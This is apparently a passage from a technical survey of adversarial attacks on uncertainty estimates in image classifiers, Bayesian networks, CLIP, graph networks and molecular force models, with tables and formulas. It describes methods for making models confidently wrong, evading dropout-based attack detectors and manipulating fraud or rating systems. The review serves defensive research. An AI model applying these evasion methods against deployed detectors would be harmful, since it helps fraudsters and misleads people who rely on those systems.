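When a classifier gets three of four answers right, the attack leaves its accuracy at 75%. Before the attack, a user could avoid the mistake by rejecting the least confident answer. Afterwards, the wrong answer is the most confident one, so a user who rejects the least confident answers first would have to reject all four to avoid it.

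The average in the last row is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Random confidences would, on average, give an AURC equal to the error rate, here 25%, so the attacked confidences are worse than random.

### The attack on confidence estimation

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack works on one image at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted label with respect to the pixels, and keep only the signs.
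2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε against those signs, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε with them, which raises it.
3. Run the network on the new image. If the label is the same as before, return this image.
4. If the label has changed, halve ε and go back to step 2. After 15 failed attempts, return the original image.

The attack applies the fast gradient sign method to the model's confidence instead of its loss. It moves correct predictions towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and wrong ones away from it. If steps of 0.005 and 0.0025 both change the label but a step of 0.00125 does not, the attack uses 0.00125.

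This attack can work with much smaller changes than an ordinary one, which must push an image across the decision boundary. It partly succeeds as soon as the model is more confident in one wrong answer than in one correct answer. But step 2 requires the true label of every image, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge as a weakness for large-scale attacks. They suggest that an attacker could guess the labels with another accurate model, or ignore the true labels. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

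### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv tested five standard networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The white-box attack used the target's own gradients. The black-box attack used the gradients of ten separately trained ResNet50 networks and queried the target only for labels. The table gives the AURC for different budgets, on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Network | Error rate | No attack | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.05 |
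|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2% | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9% | 6.7% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.5% | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% | 20.8% | 29.8% |

With a white-box budget of 0.0005, every network's AURC is already above its error rate, so its confidence is worse than random. At 0.005, the attack does nearly as much damage as is possible without changing a label. In the worst case, every wrong answer outranks every correct one. For an error rate r, the risk is then 100% until coverage reaches r, and r divided by the coverage after that, which gives an area of

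r · (1 + ln(1/r))

For EfficientNetB0 this is 55.8%, and the attack reached 55.3%. If a user kept only the 20% of answers that the network was most confident in, almost all of them would be wrong.

The black-box attack was weaker. At a budget of 0.005, only ResNet50 did worse than random, and it had the same design as the ten networks that supplied the gradients. At 0.05, all five networks did worse than random. However, at coverages above 60%, VGG16 had a higher risk with the smaller budget than the larger one, perhaps because a long straight step overshoots. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that repeated small steps would fix this.

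The smallest budgets are less practical because ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels. A budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a level, so the change is lost when the image is saved. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values just before they enter the network. The budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels, which a file can store at least in part.

### Ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

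Averaging several networks helps against small changes but hardly at all against larger ones. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ensembles of ResNet50 networks in the white-box setting, with these results:

| Networks in the ensemble | AURC, no attack | AURC, budget 0.0005 | AURC, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |

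In the black-box setting, a budget of 0.05 raised the five-network ensemble's AURC to 38.1% when the attacker used other ResNet50 networks, and to 29.1% when the attacker used networks of a different design.

Monte Carlo dropout measured uncertainty as predictive entropy over 10 or 30 passes. A direct attack targeted this entropy, while an indirect attack targeted the softmax confidence of a single pass without dropout. At a white-box budget of 0.005, the indirect attack did more damage in three of four comparisons. On MobileNetV2 with 30 passes, it raised the AURC to 62.3%, against 58.8% for the direct attack. The gap was wider when uncertainty was measured by the variance between passes. With 10 passes, the AURC was then 62.4% for the indirect attack and 45.3% for the direct one. An attacker therefore may not need to know which measure of uncertainty the system uses. In the black-box setting,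 dropout was somewhat more resilient than a plain softmax score.

SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to accept or reject each input, was no safer. Galil and El-Yaniv tested it only on CIFAR-10 in the white-box setting. One version had a risk of 0.12% when it answered 64.8% of the images. After an attack on its softmax score with a budget of 0.005, it accepted almost every image it misclassified, and the risk at the same coverage rose to 7.96%. The highest possible risk at that coverage was 5.17 / 64.8, or 7.98%, because the network misclassified 5.17% of all images.

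### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

In their 2023 paper, Ledda and colleagues removed the need for true labels by moving every input's uncertainty in the same direction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

An overconfidence attack damages a system's integrity, because people trust answers they should check. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a police officer monitoring a crowd with software that undercounts people in bad light. If the software reports low uncertainty, the officer may believe the count, and people may get hurt. An underconfidence attack damages availability. For example, a doctor might have to recheck tumour outlines that the model drew correctly, which leaves less time for other patients.

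The AURC can miss both kinds of attack because it depends only on the order of the confidences. In the example with four images, suppose an overconfidence attack changes the confidences to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The order and the curve stay the same, but a system that accepts everything above 0.7 now accepts the wrong answer too. An underconfidence attack that brings all four below 0.7 makes the same system reject everything.

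Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks. On CIFAR-10, they ran 150 steps of PGD with budgets of up to 8/255 and compared three objectives:

- The Minimum Variance Attack reduces the variance between dropout passes or ensemble members.
- The Auto-Target Attack pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class.
- The Stabilizing Attack pushes it towards whichever class is already the most likely.

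Earlier researchers devised the Auto-Target Attack to fool the classifier and its uncertainty check at the same time. The attack has to cross the decision boundary, so uncertainty rises before it falls. It also needs the true label to know which classes are wrong. The Stabilizing Attack avoids both problems and reduced uncertainty the most in the dropout experiments.

Uncertainty estimates should also flag unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100 and had networks trained on CIFAR-10 reject the images they were most uncertain about first. Without an attack, the networks mostly rejected the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images. As the perturbations of the CIFAR-100 images grew, the networks began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first.

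The result was different when the task was to outline objects in a photograph. The Minimum Variance Attack reduced uncertainty overall, but less along the objects' edges, where the label has to change abruptly. A more effective attack removed the uncertainty by pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, so that the object disappeared from the output.

Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks, while Ledda and colleagues found them the least robust method they tested. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the variance within an ensemble fell to about 10⁻⁶, against 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. But Galil and El-Yaniv measured the ranking of answers after a single gradient step, whereas Ledda and colleagues measured the size of the uncertainty after 150 steps. An ensemble's members are also fixed, so a long attack can bring all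 five networks into agreement. Dropout makes each pass random, which probably leaves some variance that the attack can't remove.

### Whether adversarial training protects uncertainty

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that adversarial training gives no significant protection, but their evidence comes from one EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary image recognition. Even this network did better than the standard version under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.0005, with an AURC of 14.5% against 29.2%, though the advantage disappeared at 0.005.

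Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, examined 23 robust networks from RobustBench. For each image, they measured the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest predictive entropy that an attack could produce. They lowered entropy with the Stabilizing Attack and raised it by minimising

−(1/C) · Σₖ ln pₖ

This is the cross-entropy against a target that gives all C classes equal probability, so it is lowest when the network is completely undecided.

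Their theoretical argument starts from two classes. Suppose the first class has a true probability of z, and an attack can always take β from the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The network with the lowest average loss under attack gives the first class a probability of

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the predicted probability is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy is 0.573 nats instead of 0.325. Adversarial training therefore makes a network less confident, so an overconfidence attack has to raise its confidence by more. Training also makes the decision boundary harder to reach, which is where entropy is highest with two classes. This protection is weaker with ten classes, because the probabilities can become almost equal without the label changing. The formula also treats β as fixed, although adversarial training is meant to reduce it.

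With a budget of 8/255, the average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 nats out of a possible 2.303, excluding one network whose lower figure Ledda and colleagues consider unreliable because of gradient masking. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 nats out of a possible 6.91. The comparison included no undefended network, so it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from adversarial training.

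A network can have a narrow span without its uncertainty being useful, since one that gave every class equal probability would have a span of zero. The network with the narrowest reliable span was underconfident before any attack, with an average confidence about 39 percentage points below its accuracy.

High robust accuracy did not guarantee reliable uncertainty either. Ledda and colleagues measured how often six robust networks gave an image from an unfamiliar CIFAR-100 class higher entropy than a CIFAR-10 image. Random guessing would score 50%. An overconfidence attack on the unfamiliar images lowered the score from 82–84% to 64–68% for five of the networks. For the sixth, which has a robust accuracy of 63.89%, the score fell from 84% to 35%.

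### Confident mistakes in CLIP

Ordinary attacks can also disrupt a model's uncertainty as a side effect. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks with a budget of only 1/255 often made CLIP less uncertain as well as less accurate. A system that used high uncertainty to detect attacks would miss these.

For each class, Lu and colleagues take the similarity sₖ between the image and the class's caption, which lies between −1 and 1, and convert it into an amount of evidence:

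αₖ = exp( (sₖ + 1) / 0.07 )

Aleatoric uncertainty is high when the evidence is spread evenly over the classes. Epistemic uncertainty, measured as C / (Σαₖ + C), is high when there is little evidence in total. A typical similarity of 0.3 gives over 100 million units of evidence, so the epistemic value is close to zero for every image and is useful only for comparing images.

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images, with a penalty when the evidence for an attacked image differed from the evidence for the original. Across 16 datasets, accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255 averaged 30.58%, barely above the best earlier method's 30.52%. The method improved accuracy mainly on unaltered images, to 54.17% against 49.91%, though unmodified CLIP scores 64.45%. They also report lower calibration error than earlier methods under attack at 2/255.

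### Uncertainty for each pixel

Developers can use attacks of this kind to improve uncertainty estimates. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) added per-pixel uncertainty estimates to SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images but gives each outline only one confidence score. To find cases where the uncertainty did not match the errors, they used two other networks to alter the images during training. One changed the colours of objects and the other bent their shapes.

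Zhou and colleagues measured the share of image patches on which the model was either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. Training on the alterations raised this share from 55.4% to 63.7% on 23 datasets unlike the training data, but lowered it from 86.9% to 81.6% on data like the training data. Training on PGD perturbations instead lowered the share on the 23 datasets to 52.9%.

The score is flawed because a model that was never uncertain would score as high as its share of accurate patches. The AURC doesn't have this flaw, and it improved from 10.2% to 9.2%. Removing the most uncertain fragments of each outline also improved the results on 17 of the 23 datasets, but it made them worse on 14 datasets when the model had trained without the alterations.

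### Calibration attacks on graphs

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as accounts in a payment system, partly by their links. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, give the example of a fraudster who makes payments to both honest and fraudulent accounts. The system still labels the fraudster's account as fraud, but its confidence might fall from 99% to 60%, too low for automatic action.

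An attacker can only add or remove whole links, and changing a single link may change the label. The white-box attack by Dang and colleagues uses gradients to estimate the effect of each possible change, avoids changes likely to alter the label, and develops several altered graphs in parallel. Earlier underconfidence attacks on images narrowed the gap between the top two classes, which can leave the entropy far below its maximum. Their attack instead pushes all the class probabilities towards equality.

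The attack succeeded in all 100 attempts and lowered confidence by 0.364 on average. Changing the target's links at random also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, so about two-thirds of the effect needed no optimisation.

Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable. An ideal underconfidence attack lowers every confidence to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, so the calibration error is the accuracy minus 1/K. For a model with 85% accuracy and seven classes, that error would be 0.71. The attacks in their experiments never produced an error above 0.17.

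Their formula for overconfidence attacks is harder to accept because, with ten classes, it gives a calibration error of 0.9 for a model that is always right and always certain. Such a model is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition. Under that definition, the calibration error after an ideal overconfidence attack is one minus the accuracy, so more accurate models are less vulnerable. In the experiments, the overconfidence attack lowered the calibration error in 6 of 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, probably because those models were underconfident before it.

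## Bayesian networks driven to high or low entropy

A perturbation that fools a Bayesian neural network under some weight settings may not fool it under others, so the network's uncertainty might reveal the attack. Several groups tested this idea in 2017 and 2018, and attackers soon responded by including the uncertainty in their objective.

### Uncertainty as a detector

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including Monte Carlo dropout. They used the fast gradient sign method on the loss of the averaged prediction. Accuracy fell quickly as the allowed perturbation grew, so averaging over weights did not make the networks robust. But three measures of uncertainty rose: predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks that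 don't predict the most common class.

Random noise also raised all three measures, although it lowered accuracy much more slowly. Rawat and colleagues suggest that the networks treat both kinds of image as lying far from the training data, and conclude that Bayesian networks could serve as detectors. However, such a detector could not distinguish adversarial images from noisy ones, such as those from a bad camera. The attack was also easy to detect, because it took a single step and did nothing to keep the uncertainty low.

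Smith and Gal compared entropy with mutual information by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives a double exposure unlike any training image. Averaging the compressed codes that an autoencoder assigns to the two digits gives a plausible digit between them. Entropy was high for both blends, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures. A detector based on entropy would therefore raise false alarms on ambiguous handwriting.

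They then tried to detect attacks on a classifier of cat and dog photographs, using 20 dropout passes per image. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen unattacked one. This chance is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than guessing.

| Attack | Entropy, no dropout | Entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout |
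|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Repeated steps | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Only mutual information was of any use when high uncertainty was treated as the sign of an attack. Flagging high entropy scored 0.07, so flagging unusually low entropy would have scored 0.93 on the same images. The repeated steps had pushed the images deep into the wrong class, where the network was more confident than on ordinary photographs. An attacker could evade this reversed detector by stopping as soon as the confidence looks normal. Part of the gap in entropy may also come from the unattacked set, which included photographs with added noise.

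A detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 did better. It measured the variance between dropout passes, and on CIFAR-10 it caught 96% of the adversarial examples from an attack not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then designed an adaptive attack, which looked for images that many random dropout versions of the network would put in the same wrong class. When the passes agree, their variance is low, so the detector doesn't flag the image. This attack evaded detection 98% of the time, but it needed larger perturbations. Smith and Gal call the dropout method a partial exception in a study where every other defence failed.

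They also found a likely reason why dropout can be evaded. They compressed MNIST images to two numbers each and mapped the network's uncertainty across the resulting plane. The map had holes where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense. They closed some of the holes by combining several separately trained dropout networks, but did not test whether this stopped an adaptive attack.

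### Climbing the entropy

An attacker can also climb the uncertainty directly. With two classes, let z be the first class's logit minus the second's, and let p be the probability of the first class. The entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is ln((1 − p)/p), which is −z. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

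The minus sign means entropy rises as z moves towards 0 from either side. The slope is zero at z = 0, the decision boundary, where entropy is highest. It is also almost zero when the network is very confident, because p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than |z| grows.

The table lists the size of this slope at several points. The last column is for the cross-entropy against equal class probabilities, the objective Ledda and colleagues used to raise entropy. With two classes, the slope of this cross-entropy is p − ½.

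| Logit gap z | Probability p | Entropy | Slope of entropy | Slope of cross-entropy against equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

An attack that changes z at each step by the slope of the entropy needs about 2,450 steps to get from 10 to 5, then just over 40 to get from 5 to 1. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient mostly avoids this slow start, but its fixed steps don't shrink near the peak. If each step moves z by 0.6, an attack that starts at 2 goes to 1.4, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, and then alternates between 0.2 and −0.4. At −0.4 the network predicts the wrong class, so the input is an adversarial example, although the attack was only meant to increase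 uncertainty.

With more than two classes, gradient ascent on the entropy can stall in another place. The slope of the entropy with respect to the logit of class i is −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H). If two of ten classes have a probability of almost one half each and the other eight have almost none, this slope is close to zero for all ten, so the ascent may stop far below the maximum entropy. The cross-entropy against equal probabilities still has a slope of about 0.1 for each of the eight unlikely classes, so it is usually the better objective for finding a maximally uncertain input.

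### Uncertainty ascent that causes mistakes

As a correct two-class prediction moves toward the decision boundary, its entropy and loss both rise. An attacker could therefore try to cause mistakes by increasing uncertainty instead of loss, which does not require the true label. Tuna, Catak and Eskil tested this in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (2021), using the variance across 50 dropout passes, which others maximize to find inputs worth labelling. On one MNIST image of a 7, the gradients of the variance and the loss had the same sign at 693 of 784 pixels, and following either gradient made the network predict a 2.

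The attacks were run on correctly classified images from three datasets. In each iteration, the hybrid attack in the last row takes one step for the loss and one for the variance.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, loss | 47.34% | 59.40% | 70.83% |
| One step, variance | 47.80% | 62.73% | 69.76% |
| Repeated steps, loss | 82.59% | 82.86% | 88.06% |
| Repeated steps, variance | 75.68% | 84.71% | 85.57% |
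| Repeated steps, variance up and then down | 65.13% | 71.60% | 81.05% |
| Repeated steps, hybrid | 85.40% | 89.92% | 90.03% |

Attacks that increased the variance caused nearly as many mistakes as attacks that increased the loss. Overshooting explains only part of this. The entropy of a two-class prediction always peaks at the decision boundary, but Tuna and colleagues argue that the variance can peak beyond it. This would happen if the dropout passes disagreed more as the image moved further from the training data. An attack that moves the image towards such a peak crosses the boundary on the way.

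The fifth row supports this explanation. In that version, the attack reverses direction once the label changes, to make the mistake look more certain. If the entropy peak is still ahead at that point, lowering entropy leads back to the correct class, and the attack fails.

The advantage of the hybrid attack is harder to interpret. Each of its two steps is as large as the single step of the other attacks, so a pixel moves twice as far per iteration wherever the signs of the two steps agree. The overall budget is the same, but a fair comparison would also give the loss-based attack double steps.

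Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021), in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, use the gradient to measure uncertainty instead of changing it. They move an input back and forth along the sign of its gradient, run the network at evenly spaced points, and use the mutual information of the outputs as an uncertainty score. An input near a decision boundary changes class as it moves and gets a high score. The method needs only one trained network, but a confident mistake far from any boundary would get a low score.

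### Steering a predictive distribution

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives two versions of a general method that can raise or lower uncertainty. The method acts on the posterior predictive distribution, which is the model's averaged prediction for an input.

The first steers an expectation. The attacker picks a quantity g that depends on the outcome y, and a target G for its average:

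minimise ‖μ(x′) − G‖², where μ(x′) is the average of g(x′, y)

If g is the outcome itself, the attack moves the mean prediction. For a classifier, g can be a list with 1 for the class that occurs and 0 for the others, which makes μ the list of class probabilities. Setting every entry of G to 1/C then pushes the classifier towards maximum entropy.

The second version steers the whole distribution towards a target distribution π_A:

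minimise KL( π_A ‖ π(y | x′) )

The target can be, for example, a bell curve with the same mean and four times the variance, or equal probabilities for all classes. With equal probabilities, the objective equals the cross-entropy in the table above, apart from a constant.

The attack estimates its gradients from random samples. For the first version, the gradient is 2(μ − G) times the gradient of μ, a product of two averages. Using the same samples for both would bias the result because their errors would be correlated, so Arce and colleagues draw a separate set for each. For example, if the true value is 1 and an estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the square of that estimate averages 1.25, while the product of two independent estimates averages 1.

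Separate samples are not enough for the second version, whose gradient contains a ratio:

gradient = −average over y from π_A of [ (average slope of π(y | x′, γ)) / (average of π(y | x′, γ)) ]

Here γ stands for one setting of the model's parameters. Suppose there are only two equally likely settings, one giving a label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. In both, the probability rises by 0.09 per unit of the logit. The correct ratio is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. An estimate from one random setting is either 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 or 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, which averages 0.5. The average estimate is 0.34 with two samples and 0.24 with four. More samples reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

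The solution is to write the correct answer as the one-sample average plus a series of corrections, each from doubling the number of samples:

0.18 = 0.50 − 0.16 − 0.10 − …

At each step, the attack picks one term at random, estimates it, and divides the estimate by the probability of picking that term. If it picks the second term a quarter of the time, for example, it multiplies that term's estimate by four. The results are noisy but unbiased, because their long-run average is the full sum. Later terms need more samples, but the attack picks them rarely enough to keep the average number of samples per step finite. An attacker facing an ensemble of five networks doesn't need this method, because they can average over all five.

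### Where the uncertainty can be raised

Arce and colleagues first tried to raise the uncertainty of a linear regression with two inputs. With 1,000 training examples, they expected the attack to fail because almost all the remaining uncertainty was random noise of the same size everywhere. With 10 examples, the attack could raise the variance by moving points away from the training data. It also worked with 1,000 examples when the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated, since the data then contain little information about what happens when the inputs depart from that correlation.

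They conclude that changing an input cannot alter aleatoric uncertainty. That holds for this regression, which assumes constant noise. But a classifier's aleatoric uncertainty varies with the input, so an attacker can raise it by moving an image towards one that looks ambiguous.

In a third example, a winery misreports the chemical measurements of a wine to a rating agency that predicts quality with a small Bayesian network. The attack aimed for a distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance, using an L2 budget of 0.7. The predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 0.9. In a related test that targeted the wine's expected value, an attacker who didn't know the network's design did almost as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the training data did worse.

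### Raising entropy on digits and lowering it on letters

For classification, Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian network with two layers of ten neurons on MNIST. They also gave it images from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many fonts. Without an attack, the network had low entropy on most digits and higher entropy on letters, so a user could filter out the letters by rejecting uncertain inputs. The attacks raised the entropy on digits and lowered it on letters.

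An L2 budget of 0.5, which is less than five brightness levels per pixel when spread evenly over an MNIST image, was enough to make the digits highly uncertain. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but at the same budget the difference in entropy between digits and letters had nearly disappeared. When a simulated user kept only the most certain images from an equal mix of digits and letters, accuracy dropped sharply at every threshold.

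One plausible reason for the difference is that the averaged prediction can have high entropy in more ways than it can have low entropy. Its entropy is high if each sampled network spreads probability across classes, or if the networks assign high probability to different classes. It is low only if nearly all of them assign high probability to the same class. But Arce and colleagues raised entropy on digits and lowered it on letters, so some of the difference may come from the images.

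On the digits, the attack on the whole distribution did better than the attack on the expectation, possibly because their objectives have different slopes. With two classes, the expectation attack's objective, the squared distance from equal probabilities, has a slope of 4(p − ½)p(1 − p). This slope almost vanishes when the prediction is confident, as it initially is for most digits, while the slope of the other attack's objective stays near one half. On the letters, where predictions start out uncertain, the two attacks performed about equally.

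Lowering entropy can be easy. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) altered unfamiliar images to make models more confident in the class they already favoured. They attacked a deep ensemble and three single-network methods, DUQ, DUE and SNGP. DUQ measures an image's distance from the centre of each class, while DUE and SNGP add a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions, to a network's features. The models were trained on either MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were notMNIST letters or SVHN photographs of house numbers. The table shows entropy in nats and the share of images rejected for confidence below 0.9, before and after the attack.

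| Method | Letters, entropy | Letters, rejected | House numbers, entropy | House numbers, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.42 → 0.26 | 44% → 26% | 0.45 → 0.34 | 53% → 43% |
| DUQ | 1.29 → 1.02 | 98% → 78% | 1.32 → 0.56 | 100% → 72% |
| DUE | 0.83 → 0.09 | 69% → 1% | 1.26 → 1.05 | 95% → 81% |
| SNGP | 1.22 → 0.23 | 80% → 17% | 1.04 → 0.04 | 90% → 2% |

SNGP rejected almost none of the house-number images after changes of about four brightness levels per colour value. No method was reliable on both datasets. DUE was the weakest on one but the most resistant of the three single-network methods on the other.

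The ensemble looks more robust than it probably is, because Zeng and colleagues attacked it with one step but attacked the other methods with ten. Their results with larger budgets suggest that the single step overshot. On images of house numbers, quadrupling the budget raised the ensemble's entropy to 0.68, higher than before the attack.

### Defences that model the attacker

A Bayesian can also treat the attacker as an unknown. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) models the attack as a random process, called a channel, that turns a clean input x into an observed input x′. It derives two kinds of defence from this channel.

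A reactive defence infers which clean inputs could have produced x′. The simplest version averages the network's predictions on the training images, weighting each image by how likely the channel is to turn it into x′. An "online" version also gives more weight to the sampled networks that best explain x′. Both versions need the whole training set at prediction time.

A proactive defence trains the network on examples drawn from the channel. If the channel always produces the worst perturbation and the network has a single setting of its weights, the defence reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The channels tested were a one-step attack with added noise, a mixture of several attacks, and a second network that learned to generate attacks.

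The defended networks were Bayesian convolutional networks for MNIST, and the attacks had an L2 budget of 2. One attack applied PGD to the predictive entropy. Another, PGD+, used 25 steps to raise the loss and 25 to raise the entropy.

| Defence | Unaltered accuracy | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack | Average loss under entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% | 89% | 0.41 |
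| Adversarial training, one step | 87% | 14% | 60% | 79% | 3.24 |
| One step with noise | 96% | 67% | 84% | 93% | 0.81 |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% | 94% | 0.43 |
| Learned attacks | 96% | 60% | 83% | 93% | 0.81 |
| Reactive, online | 89% | 81% | 84% | 88% | 3.38 |
| Reactive, offline | 87% | 77% | 85% | 86% | 9.69 |

The entropy attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only 7 points, as expected, because the attack's objective is highest when the classes are equally probable. PGD+ lowered accuracy less than PGD did, probably because raising the entropy of a misclassified image can return it to the correct class.

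The entropy attack also seems to have fallen well short of making the predictions uniform. Uniform predictions would give an average loss of 2.303, but the loss was only 0.41, even though the attack's budget was four times the one that made digits highly uncertain in the earlier experiment. The convolutional network may be harder to attack, but PGD attacked it successfully, so the entropy attack may have made little progress on images the network classified confidently. No defence gave a lower average loss against the entropy attack than the undefended network.

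Arce and colleagues credit the random channel for the large gain over adversarial training. However, they compare it with one-step adversarial training, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting. Adding noise to one-step attacks is a known remedy for that problem. Comparing it with multi-step adversarial training would be a better test.

The reactive defences have the highest accuracy under PGD, but they may be masking their gradients. The offline version has an average loss of 10.18 on unaltered images, although it classifies 87% of them correctly. Even if the correct class barely won on those 87%, the loss on the rest would have to average more than 60 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ or less for the correct class. Outputs this extreme hid the gradients in defensive distillation.

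A test similar to the one with digits and letters mixed MNIST with Fashion-MNIST. The attack raised the entropy of the digits while trying to make the network misclassify them, and lowered the entropy of the clothing. Each network then kept the half of the images it was more certain about. The networks trained on mixed or learned attacks were the most accurate on the images they kept, at every attack budget. The reactive defences did worse, even without an attack.

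Regression has no decision boundary where an entropy attack would stop, so the attack can ruin the prediction as well. On wine quality scores, which ranged from 3 to 8, it raised the undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to 15.63, three times the width of the scale. Training on learned attacks kept the error at 0.89. An undefended system could catch many of these attacks by rejecting impossible scores, but an attacker could avoid that check by limiting how far the prediction moves.

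## The ammonia molecule and the search for inputs worth labelling

Developers can also use adversarial attacks to choose new training examples, by searching for inputs that make a model uncertain. This is most useful when each example takes a long time to label, as it does for the neural networks that chemists train to predict the forces between atoms. The attack moves the atoms of a molecule until several networks predict different forces, and a slow but trusted program then calculates the correct ones.

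### Neural interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the positions of a group of atoms and returns their energy. The force on each atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position. A molecular dynamics simulation uses these forces to move every atom over a tiny time step, then recalculates the forces and repeats. With steps of half a femtosecond (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), it takes 10,000 steps to simulate five trillionths of a second.

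Density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation in quantum chemistry, calculates the energy and forces from the behaviour of the electrons. According to *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025), neural potentials predict in milliseconds what quantum calculations take hours to produce. A neural potential inherits the errors of the method that labelled its training data. Its uncertainty estimates therefore cover only how far its predictions may be from that method's results, as *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* points out.

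Neural potentials become unreliable away from their training data, and simulations tend to reach these unreliable regions. Van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials*, describe "holes", deep energy minima that exist only in the model. Because forces push atoms towards lower energy, a simulation can fall into a hole and stay there, or become numerically unstable.

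### Selecting a query or constructing one

In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which examples to label, usually from a set of candidates. Van der Oord and colleagues tried this on 489 configurations of crystalline silicon, starting with one and repeatedly adding the configuration with the most uncertain forces. Training on about 5% of the data gave good accuracy on the rest, and the error fell much faster than with random selection. *The ANI-1ccx and ANI-1x data sets, coupled-cluster and density functional theory properties* describes a similar process for ANI-1x, a potential for organic molecules. Its developers generated new configurations by simulation and by distorting molecules, then used an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which to label.

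Selection can only pick configurations that are among the candidates, and simulations mostly produce familiar ones. The probability of a configuration with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where kT is a measure of thermal energy. At room temperature, kT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so a configuration 6 kcal/mol above the minimum is about 22,000 times less likely than one at the minimum. Chemical reactions often pass through such rare configurations.

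The alternative is query synthesis, in which the learning program constructs the input itself. The person labelling the input may not be able to make sense of it. In 1992, Baum and Lang asked people to label images of handwritten characters that a program had constructed, and many contained no recognisable character.

A DFT program can label configurations no chemist has ever seen, because the calculation doesn't require recognising the molecule. But a query has to be plausible as well as uncertain to be useful. If the search pushes two atoms almost on top of each other, the forces become enormous, and Cezar and colleagues note that training on such structures can make a potential less accurate overall.

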